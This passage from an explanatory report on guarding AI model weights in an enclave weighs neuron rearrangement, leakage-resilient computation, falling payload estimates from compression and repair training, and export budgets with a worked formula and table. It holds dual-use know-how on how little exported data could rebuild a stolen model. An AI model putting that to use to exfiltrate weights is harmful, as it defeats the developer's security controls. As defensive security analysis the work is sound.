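A developer can also regularly replace the passwords and encryption keys in an enclave. Leaked information about an old key becomes useless if the key no longer opens anything, including messages an attacker recorded earlier, and nobody can calculate the new key from it. But regular replacement doesn't prevent a new theft, because the names, lengths and similar details of just two exports can carry a complete key.

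### Rearranging the weights

Many different weight files also describe the same model. If a developer changes the order of the neurons in a layer and reorders their connections to match, the model behaves exactly as before. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed doing this regularly so that pieces stolen at different times would be harder to put together. He presented it as a way to inconvenience attackers and did not claim that it would restore a budget. Brown and colleagues tested a rearrangement of this general kind in 2026 and found that an attacker could undo it.

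Even a rearrangement that nobody could undo in practice would add very little uncertainty. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(10,000!) bits, which is about 118,000 bits, or 15 KB. For a hundred such layers, the total is 1.5 MB. Under the rule for successor models, *D* is therefore at most 1.5 MB, and the new ledger has to start with the whole old charge.

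The refreshed keys do better because their designers built in a hard mathematical problem that keeps leaks from different periods from adding up. Trained weights have no such protection. Also, many exports record only the model's behavior, such as its answers to a set of questions. Rearranging the weights doesn't change those answers, so somebody training an imitation could combine answers from before and after the rearrangement.

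Rearranging would also get in the way of research, because the 512th number in January's activation file might belong to a different neuron from the 512th number in February's. To compare the files, researchers would need a list matching the old order to the new one, and anyone who broke into their computers would get that list too.

Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* (2012), describe a more thorough disguise that rewrites any program as a long series of small steps. An attacker who learns a limited number of bits about each step learns nothing beyond what the program's ordinary answers reveal, however often the program runs. The rewritten program is very slow. With a typical security setting of 128, each elementary operation in the original becomes a step of roughly 100,000 operations, ignoring constant factors.

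Goldwasser and Rothblum's method also requires each leak to depend on only one step of the computation. They explain that some programs can't be protected at all if a single leaked bit can depend on the program's entire internal state. A visiting researcher's program can read all the weights and export a summary of them, so the method doesn't cover it.

### When the payload estimate falls

Exports that looked safe can become dangerous later, even if nothing more leaves the enclave. Suppose a developer estimates the payload at 50 GB, sets a shared limit of 25 GB, and has exported 12 GB when better compression cuts the estimate to 10 GB. The recorded exports now exceed the estimated payload by 2 GB. The developer can block further exports but can't recall the files that have already left.

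Under the new estimate, the guarantee ended when the total reached 10 GB, perhaps months ago. This doesn't mean that anybody has stolen the model, since a thief would have had to fill five sixths of the exported data with weights.

Estimates of how much data a thief would need to export have already fallen. Earlier research, which required compressed models to run efficiently, reached about fourfold compression with little loss of quality. That implies a payload of 250 GB for a 1 TB model. Brown and colleagues estimated 10 to 60 GB. They dropped the efficiency requirement, since a thief can repair a damaged copy with more training. They made a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16 times smaller, and after repair its score on a standard knowledge test had fallen only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Measurements on a model with 70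 billion parameters suggested that 160-fold compression may be possible, which would reduce the payload to about 6 GB, but they didn't fully test that model's abilities.

A better way to repair an incomplete copy of the weights can work on files exported years ago, but a better way to pack weights into files helps only a thief who already knew it when the files left. The developer usually can't tell what a thief knew at the time, so it should apply the new estimate to the whole ledger.

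A recount may help a little. If the gate's records show that 3 GB of the 12 GB was exact copies of earlier files, the corrected total is just over 9 GB, which is below 10 GB but not comfortably.

The developer could also try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this with additional training, but the compressed size rose by only 3% to 10%, so a 10 GB payload would grow to 11 GB at most. They had more success with watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when the developer stored a particular copy. A watermark could help the developer recognise a stolen model, but only if it was in place before the theft. The watermark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

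If the recount doesn't bring the total far enough below the payload, the developer can replace the model with one trained from scratch and start a new ledger, but the old model remains exposed.

### Keeping a margin

A developer can allow for falling estimates when it sets the budget. Let *P* be today's payload estimate and *f* the factor by which it might fall while the model still needs protection. Let *m* be the share of the payload that a thief must lack for the copy to be useless. The budget should then be at most

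(1 − *m*) × *P* / *f*

If the payload is estimated at 50 GB, that estimate could fall fivefold, and a thief must always lack at least half the payload, then the limit on total exports is 0.5 × 50 / 5, or 5 GB. If the estimate does fall to 10 GB, a thief who collected every export still lacks 5 GB.

The factor *f* must cover the whole time the model needs protection, including the years after exports stop, because thieves can keep old files and wait for better methods. If the estimate falls by a factor *g* each year and the model needs protection for *T* years, *f* is *g* to the power of *T*. The table gives the resulting limits for a 50 GB payload when a thief must lack at least half.

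| Yearly fall in the estimate | Limit for two years of protection | Limit for five years of protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 GB | 25 GB |
| Factor of 1.5 | 11 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Factor of 2 | 6.3 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Factor of 3 | 2.8 GB | 0.1 GB |

A 5 GB limit is therefore enough for five years only if the estimate falls by no more than a factor of about 1.38 a year. There are too few studies to tell whether that is realistic. The share *m* is equally uncertain.

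A developer can raise a limit later but can't take back exports, so it makes sense to start low and recalculate every year. Suppose that after two years the estimate is still 50 GB and the expected yearly fall is still a factor of 1.38. Only three years of protection remain, so *f* drops from 5 to about 2.6 and the limit rises to 9.5 GB. This gives researchers another 4.5 GB without resetting the count of their earlier exports.

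If the estimate has fallen to 15 GB instead, the limit drops to about 2.9 GB. A developer that has already exported 4 GB has to stop exporting, but a thief with every exported file would still be 11 GB short of the payload.
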